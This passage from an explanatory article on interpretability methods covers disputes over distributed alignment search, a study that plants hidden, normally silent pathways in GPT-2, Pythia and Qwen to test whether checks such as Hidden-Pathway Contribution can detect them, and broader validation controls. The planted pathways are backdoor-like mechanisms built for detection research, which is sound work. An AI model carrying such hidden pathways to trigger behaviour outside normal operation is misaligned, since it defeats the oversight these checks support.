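Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The MLP direction closed nearly half the logit gap but changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. A drop from 50.5% to 50.25% in the probability of the right name would close half the gap without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so one that closes nearly half the gap matters, and three of them would change the answer. In the experiments on facts, Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and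 tested on the same pair, so it might have learned only to return the other answer.

In the name task, both groups agree that the layer 8 MLP carries little or none of the information. They disagree about whether DAS found something misleading there or just failed. A researcher who doesn't already know the circuit could easily mistake a direction that closes 46.7% of the gap for a discovery, so the warning is justified. But the best evidence for it comes from patching the whole MLP and from the random weights, and the null-space test alone would not have been enough.

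Patching the whole MLP also doesn't rule out that two real signals in it cancel. Grant and colleagues give the example output h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄, where h₁ and h₂ are always equal. For (1, 1, 1, 1) the output is 1. Copying only h₂ from (3, 3, −1, −1) gives (1, 3, 1, 1), which changes the output to −1. Makelov and colleagues think it unlikely that near-perfect cancellation occurs in every MLP where such a direction can be found.

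### Planting pathways on purpose

Such disputes are hard to settle in an ordinary model because nobody knows for certain which of its successes it produced in the normal way. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore added hidden pathways of their own to GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. These pathways resemble the fooling circuits in image models, but they are meant to test detection methods.

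Each planted unit measures the input to a later MLP along some direction and stays at zero until the reading exceeds the highest value that any test prompt produces, plus a margin. The units therefore never affect the model's answers to those prompts, but an intervention can switch them on. Liu and Chen planted 24 at a time and sent their output to four kinds of destination:

- Silent pathways write their output directly, as new units.
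- Hijacking pathways push an existing neuron outside its usual range.
- Distributed pathways spread the same push over 64 neurons.
- In-range pathways use 128 neurons and keep each one within its usual range, so that only the combination of values is unnatural.

In one task, the models completed phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet" with "is" or "are". In the other, they completed phrases such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions, including whole-activation patches, difference-of-means pushes and several forms of DAS, and compared the results of each with the planted units on and off. They counted an intervention as a wrong-mechanism success if it produced the predicted answer but the answer flipped back with the units off.

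They then tested whether distance from the natural activations at the point of intervention could identify these cases. They scored each measure by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen genuine one. Perfect detection scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means the measure tends to give genuine successes the higher readings.

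On the "he" or "she" task, the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance from the local manifold scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model. Neither exceeded 0.62 on the other task. The successes that relied on planted pathways were often closer to natural activations than the genuine ones were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small push can be enough for a planted pathway to change the decision, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. If so, the exact scores depend on the strength of the planted pathways, which they fixed in advance. Distance scored higher, from 0.53 to 0.84, when they included failed interventions and looked for any decision that got more than half its margin from a planted pathway. So distance gives some information about hidden pathways, but not among interventions that appear to have worked, where researchers most need it.

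Grant and colleagues had proposed a different check, which adds the unnatural part of a patched activation to other natural activations and measures how much the output changes. Scores for successful interventions ranged from 0.23 to 0.87.

### Hidden-Pathway Contribution

Liu and Chen's own method examines the layers after the intervention. Hidden-Pathway Contribution, or HPC, works as follows:

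1. Run the model on ordinary prompts and record the range of every later MLP neuron at the final token, separately for each answer. The range leaves out the most extreme 0.1% of values at either end.
2. Run the intervention and note which answer wins and by how much.
3. Repeat the run, forcing each later neuron to stay within its recorded range for that answer, one layer after another.
4. Divide the lost part of the winning margin by the typical margin on ordinary prompts. If the margin did not shrink, the score is 0.

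If the typical margin is 4 and the restriction cuts the margin from 5 to 1, HPC is 1. In the three-unit network, unit 3 is always 0 for class A. Holding it at 0 would remove the whole total when the difference is added to B's example 1. It would change nothing when the difference is added to B's example 2, where unit 1 has a value that it also has for a real A. A change within the null space doesn't affect later neurons, so its HPC is 0, however far it moves the activation from natural ones.

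HPC had an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 on silent, hijacking and distributed pathways across all models and both tasks. The table shows the results for the "he" or "she" task. The last column comes from a version that first moves each layer's activations onto a flat approximation of the natural region, fitted to the 30 nearest natural activations for the same answer.

| Model | Distance from local manifold, all pathways | HPC, first three kinds | HPC, in-range | HPC with projection, in-range |
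|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.35–0.46 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.25–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.34–0.43 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21–0.32 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Liu and Chen acknowledge that the high scores are less impressive than they look. HPC looks for neurons outside their usual range, and three of the four kinds of pathway were designed to put neurons there. For silent pathways, enforcing the range is nearly the same as switching off the planted units, which is how the team defined the right answer. The scores are also averages over many set-ups. When the team pooled the GPT-2 results for this task, HPC scored only 0.68 to 0.77 on the same three kinds.

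HPC often fails on in-range pathways, which are the real test, because no neuron leaves its range and there is nothing to restrict. Projection helps in the Pythia models. In Qwen, it raised the score on the "is" or "are" task from 0.63 to 0.85, but no method reliably beat guessing on the "he" or "she" task.

### Why optimized interventions carry more risk

Liu and Chen also trained DAS on models that already contained planted pathways. In 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on the "he" or "she" task, a silent, hijacking or distributed pathway contributed more than half the margin. The model's own mechanism was still there, but the planted one was easier to use. On the "is" or "are" task, where the natural signal is stronger, this happened in at most 7% of successes in GPT-2 but in 17% to 76% in the larger models.

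They barred DAS from using the direction it had found in the unmodified model and the 32 directions along which activations vary most. If this removes the genuine signal, any success must come from elsewhere. Restricted DAS still succeeded in 8% to 26% of attempts on "he" or "she" with those three kinds of pathway, and planted pathways were dominant in at least three quarters of the successes. A high score for a learned swap is therefore weak evidence about the normal mechanism, particularly if the search excluded the directions most likely to carry the signal.

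An optimizer searches a huge number of directions for one that produces the answer, so if one of them leads through a shortcut, the optimizer is likely to find it. Patching in a whole natural activation involves no search, and a difference of means has only its strength to adjust. These simpler methods can also reach a hidden pathway, but only by accident, as when a difference of means switched on unit 3 in the small network. Optimization doesn't always leave the natural region. For example, the search for answers between two weekdays ended near the natural ring.

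Penalising unnatural activity in later layers can steer DAS away from those three kinds of pathway. When GPT-2 chose between "he" and "she", the penalty cut the share of successes that depended mainly on them from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But the penalty can favour the normal mechanism only if the search is allowed to find it. It did not help restricted DAS, which succeeded less often and still relied on planted pathways for at least 92% of its successes.

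### Hidden pathways in unmodified models

Planted pathways show what a method can detect, but not how often such pathways arise on their own. Liu and Chen looked for them in the four unmodified models, adding the name task to the other two tasks. They flagged any success with an HPC above 1, meaning that activity outside the usual ranges had supplied more than a typical margin. For whole-activation patches, differences of means and unrestricted DAS, they flagged at most 0.8% of successes in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none in Qwen.

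Restricted DAS also passed HPC in most cases. When the team excluded only two directions, the one DAS had found before and the one along which activations vary most, DAS succeeded 2,232 times in Pythia-6.9B, and HPC flagged none of these successes. This fits Wu and colleagues' view that a genuine signal can span more directions than a researcher expects.

Qwen was the exception, with HPC flagging 49 of 154 successes (about 32%) in the same restricted search on "is" or "are". Excluding the top four directions of variation instead of one gave 47 of 155 (about 30%). On "he" or "she", the corresponding shares were 14% and 12%. Only about 6% of attempts on "is" or "are" succeeded, so the flagged cases were about 2% of attempts. All of them came from interventions at the final token in layer 20, which drove neurons that are active on ordinary prompts beyond their usual range. Liu and Chen call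 these cases candidates because they cannot be confirmed without planted units. Self-repair could also distort the score if later layers react to the restriction itself.

The near absence of flags elsewhere is evidence only against pathways that HPC can detect. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when individual neurons left their ranges, but at most 2.6% when they stayed within them. If a large share of a real model's successes relied on unnatural combinations of ordinary values, HPC would flag almost none of them. HPC also restricts only MLP neurons at the final token, so it could miss a pathway that runs through attention heads or earlier tokens. In the two largest models, the team examined only every second layer.

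## How to validate a finding made outside the normal regime

No single check, including Hidden-Pathway Contribution, can detect every abnormal route through a network. The checks a researcher needs depend on the claim. Suppose a team computes a direction v from formal and informal emails, adds it to a chatbot's activations, and gets stiffer replies. The team could claim that v carries information about formality, that adding v makes replies more formal, that the model uses v when nobody intervenes, or that nothing else makes its replies formal. Evidence for one of these claims may be of little use in judging the others.

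### Matching the evidence to the claim

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts such claims using Judea Pearl's scheme. Observations support claims about correlations, such as that replies tend to be formal when the reading along v is high. Interventions support claims about average effects, such as that adding v makes replies to a given set of prompts more formal. Counterfactual claims concern a single case, such as that this reply would have been casual if the reading along v had been lower.

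Observing that high readings accompany formal replies doesn't establish that one causes the other, because legal questions might cause both. A push that works on most prompts may still fail on some, so its average effect can't establish what would have happened in a particular case.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled data. Part of the problem is easier in a neural network than in medicine, though. A doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient, but a researcher can change one activation and rerun the same prompt with the same random draws. The rerun shows what that change would have done, but not what less formality would have done, because lowering v might also make the reply shorter or ruder, and someone has to decide which other properties of the reply should stay fixed.

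| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| v carries information about formality | Readings along v separate new formal and informal texts that match in topic and length |
| Adding v affects the output | On new prompts, replies change more than they do with control vectors of matched size |
| The model uses v on ordinary inputs | Raising and lowering v within its natural range changes replies through later units in their usual states, and natural differences in v predict replies to unmodified prompts |
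| v is the only mechanism | Replies lose their formality when v no longer carries the information, and interventions chosen to expose other routes find none |

The claim that a mechanism is the only one is the hardest to support. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. The output stays correct when either unit is ablated to zero, so A and B each look like a complete circuit. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, since the two are equally small. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 does help, because the output changes to 1, which wouldn't happen if it depended only on B. Setting B to 1 rules out A alone in the same way. In a large network, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish the candidates, so "the only mechanism" can only mean the only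 one among the alternatives that someone tested.

Researchers often word their claims more strongly than their methods support. Joshi and colleagues used a language model, with human oversight, to classify 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models. Of the 185 it could score, 53.5% used language that could imply more than the method supports, such as "the circuit" for a result from activation patching. The figure is rough, since it ranged from 34% to 66% when seven language models repeated the classification. The paper also classifies the word "encodes" inconsistently, as a counterfactual claim in its coding rules and as an observation in its checklist for authors. Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured wording, not whether the findings were true.

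### Controls of equal size

Matched controls show whether any push of the same size would have had the same effect. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares difference-of-means steering with three kinds of control. The first matches the steering vector's length. The second is computed from the same examples in the same way, but with shuffled labels, to catch artifacts of the method. The third and strictest changes the model's output on unrelated prompts by as much as the steering vector does, because vectors of equal length can differ greatly in how much they disrupt the model. Steering had an average gain of 0.124 (95% interval 0.105 to 0.144), while all three controls had gains near zero.

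Validation requires more than one control vector. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* used one random direction, which lowered the rate of social events by 6.6 percentage points at the second-highest strength. Gao and colleagues used five random vectors, and their main standardized effect ranged only from 4.84 to 5.06 depending on which one they subtracted.

Yet the average effect fell to about zero when the team swapped the meanings of the answer labels, a dependence that random vectors alone could not have revealed. Random controls show that the direction matters, but to find out what it represents, a researcher needs a comparison vector for each plausible confound, such as letter, length or topic. The random-difference control in the plateau experiments was instead meant to match the covariance of natural activations.

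### The same analysis on a network that has learned nothing

If an analysis finds the same structure in a network with random weights, training did not put it there. The best-known early use of this check was on saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most for an image classifier's label. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, working down from the top layer, and recomputed the maps. Maps from the plain gradient and GradCAM changed. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without any training.

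Looking at the maps wasn't a reliable way to tell. With another method, integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the team randomized several blocks of layers, even though the map's positive and negative values no longer correlated with the originals.

One weakness of the check is that its result depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on pictures that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed earlier, passed these tests because it highlighted the right object and gave a visibly different map for a random network. One likely reason for the earlier failure is that when a picture contains a single object, a good explanation looks much like an outline of that object. A randomized control is informative only if a network that has learned the task should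 give a different result from one that hasn't.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had deliberately left out the correction for testing many places at once. At the usual 5% threshold, a thousand comparisons with no real effect produce about fifty false positives.

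For neural networks, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes running the entire analysis on B randomized copies and counting how many score at least as well as the real network:

p = (1 + number of copies that do as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048. With 100 copies it is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The paper applies this test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, predicted whether a film review was positive far better than guessing. But the test could not distinguish the trained model from its 100 randomized copies at any layer. When probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test. Probes for the locations of places explained about 45% of the variation using Pythia-160M's token embeddings alone, and still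 explained about 38% after the embeddings passed through random layers. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones.

These results show that the probe's accuracy was poor evidence of anything BERT's layers had computed. A random network still passes on much of the information in its input, and a word like "dreadful" is a good clue to a review's sentiment. The results don't rule out that BERT represents sentiment.

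SAEs have a similar problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized versions of them. A language model described each sampled feature based on text that activated it, then used the description to judge whether marked tokens in other text would activate it. Researchers commonly treat accurate judgments as a sign that a feature is meaningful. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. Scores fell nearly to chance only when the team replaced every token's vector with fresh noise each time the token appeared.

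The variety of tokens that features respond to did separate the models. In the trained models, this variety grew in later layers, while features in the random models tended to respond to one token or a few. A feature that is active only on the word "the" is very easy to describe, so it scores well even if it doesn't reflect any learned computation.

Besides randomizing the whole network, researchers can randomize a single block to test whether that block matters, or use a partly trained checkpoint to see when in training a result appeared. Steering experiments may need these milder controls, because a fully random language model writes gibberish with or without steering.

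### A curve over strengths

A result found at only one steering strength may depend on a lucky choice of strength, or may exist only far outside the natural range. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* reports results at six strengths. Compared with no steering, steering had reliable effects in both directions only at the two highest. At strength 4, both 95% intervals excluded zero, but after correction for multiple comparisons both p-values were 0.055, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. At strength 8, only steering away from social events had a significant effect after correction. Someone who had tested a single strength could have reported success, failure or an effect in one direction only.

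The same sensitivity affects attempts to show that a simple explanation matches a network. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) simplified a classifier of handwritten digits by keeping only the 256 of 512 units in one layer whose activations varied most. Asiaee then replaced some of the kept units' activations with their values from another image, in both the full and the simplified network, and checked whether the two networks still gave the same answer. They agreed 99.0% of the time when each kept unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. A claim that the simplified network is faithful therefore means little unless it states how severe the test was.

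A curve is most useful when its horizontal axis marks the natural range, as the dose scale does for ablation, so readers can see whether an effect begins within that range.

### Methods that fail in different ways

Agreement between two methods adds little evidence if the same mistake could explain both results. If the formal emails in a dataset are longer than the informal ones, a probe and a difference of means built from those emails will both pick up length. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a collection in which every honest text is also formal. The data can't show whether a feature represents honesty or formality unless it includes texts that have one property without the other.

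Disagreement between methods can suggest that a model makes little use of information it contains. Joshi and colleagues recount that probes could read parts of speech from BERT with more than 97% accuracy, but that removing the information those probes used had little effect on the model's ability to predict words. *What Can We Actually Steer?* found a similar gap between detection and steering. A sound case that a model uses a signal therefore combines observing the signal with interventions that add and remove it, and draws on at least two independently built sets of texts.

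Even when these agree, the intervention may work through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. The researcher therefore also needs a downstream check, such as Hidden-Pathway Contribution or the layer-by-layer comparison that Geirhos and colleagues made for visualizations.

### Predicting what the unmodified network will do

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network partly as being able to predict its behaviour from knowledge of its mechanisms, even on arbitrary inputs. The most direct test of a claim about how a network works in ordinary use is to predict its behaviour on unmodified inputs, because nothing in that run is artificial.

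Huang, Tao and colleagues tried this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, a 2025 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. In one of their five tasks, the model had to say whether an item's price lay between two limits. Earlier work had found that such a model compares the price with each limit and then combines the results. Huang and colleagues used DAS to locate the results of these comparisons in the activations.

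To predict whether the model would answer a new prompt correctly, they copied the intermediate result from that prompt's run into runs on prompts the model had answered correctly. If the patched runs gave the answers the algorithm implied, they predicted that the model would get the new prompt right. The prediction relied on patching, but the model's answer to the new prompt came from an ordinary run.

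They then changed the prompts in ways that should not matter, such as using another currency, adding typing errors or translating the names, and chose changes that lowered the model's accuracy. They scored each method by its AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones. With a new currency, their method scored 0.856, compared with 0.631 for the model's own confidence. On the name task with names from another language, it scored 0.997 against 0.767. Their method did best in eight of ten such settings and beat the earlier methods by an average of 13.84%. It lost in some cases, such as longer prompts in an instruction-following task, where it scored 0.860 and the model's confidence in its answer scored 0.931.

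That comparison mixes two differences, because the new method uses different activations and also works differently from a confidence score. Huang and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training the same kind of probe on the causal parts of the activation, which carried the intermediate results, and on background parts. The probes trained on the causal parts predicted better in seven of the ten settings.

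The study also found places in early layers where swaps worked almost perfectly but predicted correctness poorly. The model probably computes these values whether or not it goes on to answer correctly, so a successful intervention doesn't guarantee a successful prediction. The study is good evidence that mechanisms found by intervention can matter in ordinary runs, but it mostly covers tasks whose algorithm was at least partly known, and it tests only predictions of whether an answer is right.

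### Looking at results before the experiment ends

All of these tests produce averages over a limited number of runs. Researchers often stop a test when the running average looks good, or concentrate on cases that seem likely to fail. Ordinary confidence intervals don't account for either practice.

Asiaee begins by having the researcher declare which inputs and interventions the average should cover. If each run gives a score between 0 and 1 and the researcher fixes the number of runs n in advance, a simple 95% interval extends either side of the average by

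√(ln 40 / 2n)

or 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 runs. For someone who wants to check after every run and stop at any time, the simplest valid interval replaces 40 with about 66n². At 1,000 runs it extends 9.5 points either side, more than twice as far.

A better method is to imagine a gambler who bets against each candidate value of the true average. If the candidate is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20. Asiaee rejects every candidate against which the gambler reaches that multiple, and the remaining candidates form the interval. This interval is much narrower than the simpler method's when scores vary little. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, the betting method needed 102 runs to establish that restoring 13 heads recovered at least 90% of the lost behaviour, while the simpler method needed 1,875.

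Researchers can also search for failures by running some kinds of intervention more often than others, then reweighting the results so that the average isn't distorted. If one kind makes up 1% of the declared set but 20% of the runs, each of its results gets a weight of 0.01/0.20, or one twentieth. If researchers test 144 heads and report the best, dividing the permitted 5% error among all 144 keeps the chance that the reported interval misses the true value to at most 5%.

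None of this shows that a measurement has found the right mechanism, as Asiaee acknowledges. A circuit of only three heads also passed the 90% mark, after 110 runs. The interval shows how precisely the researcher knows a circuit's score, and both circuits can have a good score.

### A direction for formality, with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. The team computes v from 1,000 formal and 1,000 informal emails. Readings along v average 8 on the formal emails and 2 on the informal ones, a natural gap of 6. A push of 20 raises the share of replies that readers judge formal from 40% to 85%.

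Twenty control vectors with the same norm as v, built from randomly paired emails, raise the share by at most 11 points. v raises it by 45, more than any of the controls, so p is 1/21, or 0.048. But a vector built from long and short emails raises the share by 25 points, because the formal emails in the collection are longer. The team therefore rebuilds v from emails of equal length. The natural gap is still 6, but the gain from a push of 20 drops from 45 to 32 points.

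Readings along the new v classify 91% of fresh emails correctly. Directions built the same way in 100 randomized copies of the model average 84%, and none exceeds 88%. Training therefore contributes to the accuracy (p = 0.01), but 34 of the 41 percentage points above guessing don't depend on it, because words such as "Dear" and "hey" are enough to reach 84%.

The team then measures a whole curve, with a control vector of equal length at each strength.

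| Strength of push | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal replies with v | 28% | 34% | 40% | 46% | 52% | 61% | 72% |
| Formal replies with control | 40% | 41% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 42% | 44% |

A push equal to the natural gap gives 12 points, which is the figure that matters for ordinary use.

Next, volunteers rewrite 500 casual messages formally without changing their content. A direction built from these pairs adds 10 points at strength 6, so the effect doesn't depend on the emails. The team also holds the reading along v at its average while the model answers formal emails, and the share of formal replies falls from 80% to 71%. The drop is further evidence for v, but most replies are still formal, so v can't be the only mechanism.

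Holding later neurons within their usual ranges removes 1 of the 12 points at strength 6 and 20 of the 32 points at strength 20. Most of the original effect, at strength 20, therefore came from activity that ordinary emails don't produce.

Finally, the team predicts in advance that unmodified customer letters with higher readings along v will get more formal replies. When one letter got a formal reply and another got a casual one, v ranks the pair correctly 74% of the time. Counting formal words in the letters is right 66% of the time, and combining the two measures raises this to 77%, so v adds information not captured by the word count. On legal questions, v is right only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

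The 12-point gain comes from 2,000 prompts, each run once with v and once with a control. The difference for one prompt can range from −1 to 1, which doubles the width of the simple intervals. If the team fixed the 2,000 prompts in advance, the interval is 12 ± 6 points. If it stopped when the result looked good, the simple interval is 12 ± 14 points, which includes zero, so the team would need the gambler's method or more prompts.

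The team can now claim that, in this model, v modestly affects formality at natural strengths and helps predict it in customer letters. The team hasn't shown that v is the model's representation of formality, or that v matters for legal questions.

### Rare behaviour and extreme states

One objection to this approach is that tests on ordinary inputs miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something harmful on one prompt in a million. A test on 10,000 typical prompts has about a 1% chance of including such a prompt, but a service that handles 100 million prompts a day would receive about a hundred of them. A mechanism that appeared inactive in the test could cause the harmful behaviour in all of those cases.

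Joshi and colleagues compare this kind of problem to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. They look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. An extreme intervention can similarly reveal a difference that doesn't show in normal operation, so a finding's failure to predict typical behaviour is not a reason to discard it.

The objection is a good reason to test a wider range of inputs, including hostile prompts, long conversations and unusual languages, but it doesn't make every extreme state relevant. When a push reveals harmful behaviour, the useful next step is to search for a prompt that causes the same behaviour without the push. Finding one shows that the behaviour can occur in use, even if only rarely. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it can't, because nobody can try every prompt.

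Exploratory work needs less proof. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts work meant to generate hypotheses, so a strange image or an odd reply from a steered model can be worth following up before it has passed any of these tests.

Sometimes researchers need to study the extreme state itself, because someone will put the model in it. Anyone who can download a model's weights can also steer it or delete its components, so a developer who wants to know what such a person could achieve should test those interventions at full strength. These tests still need matched controls, repeated runs and accurate uncertainty intervals, but the activations don't need to be natural. If a developer releases a model with a steering vector permanently added, the steered state is that model's normal regime, and researchers should record its natural activations with the vector in place.
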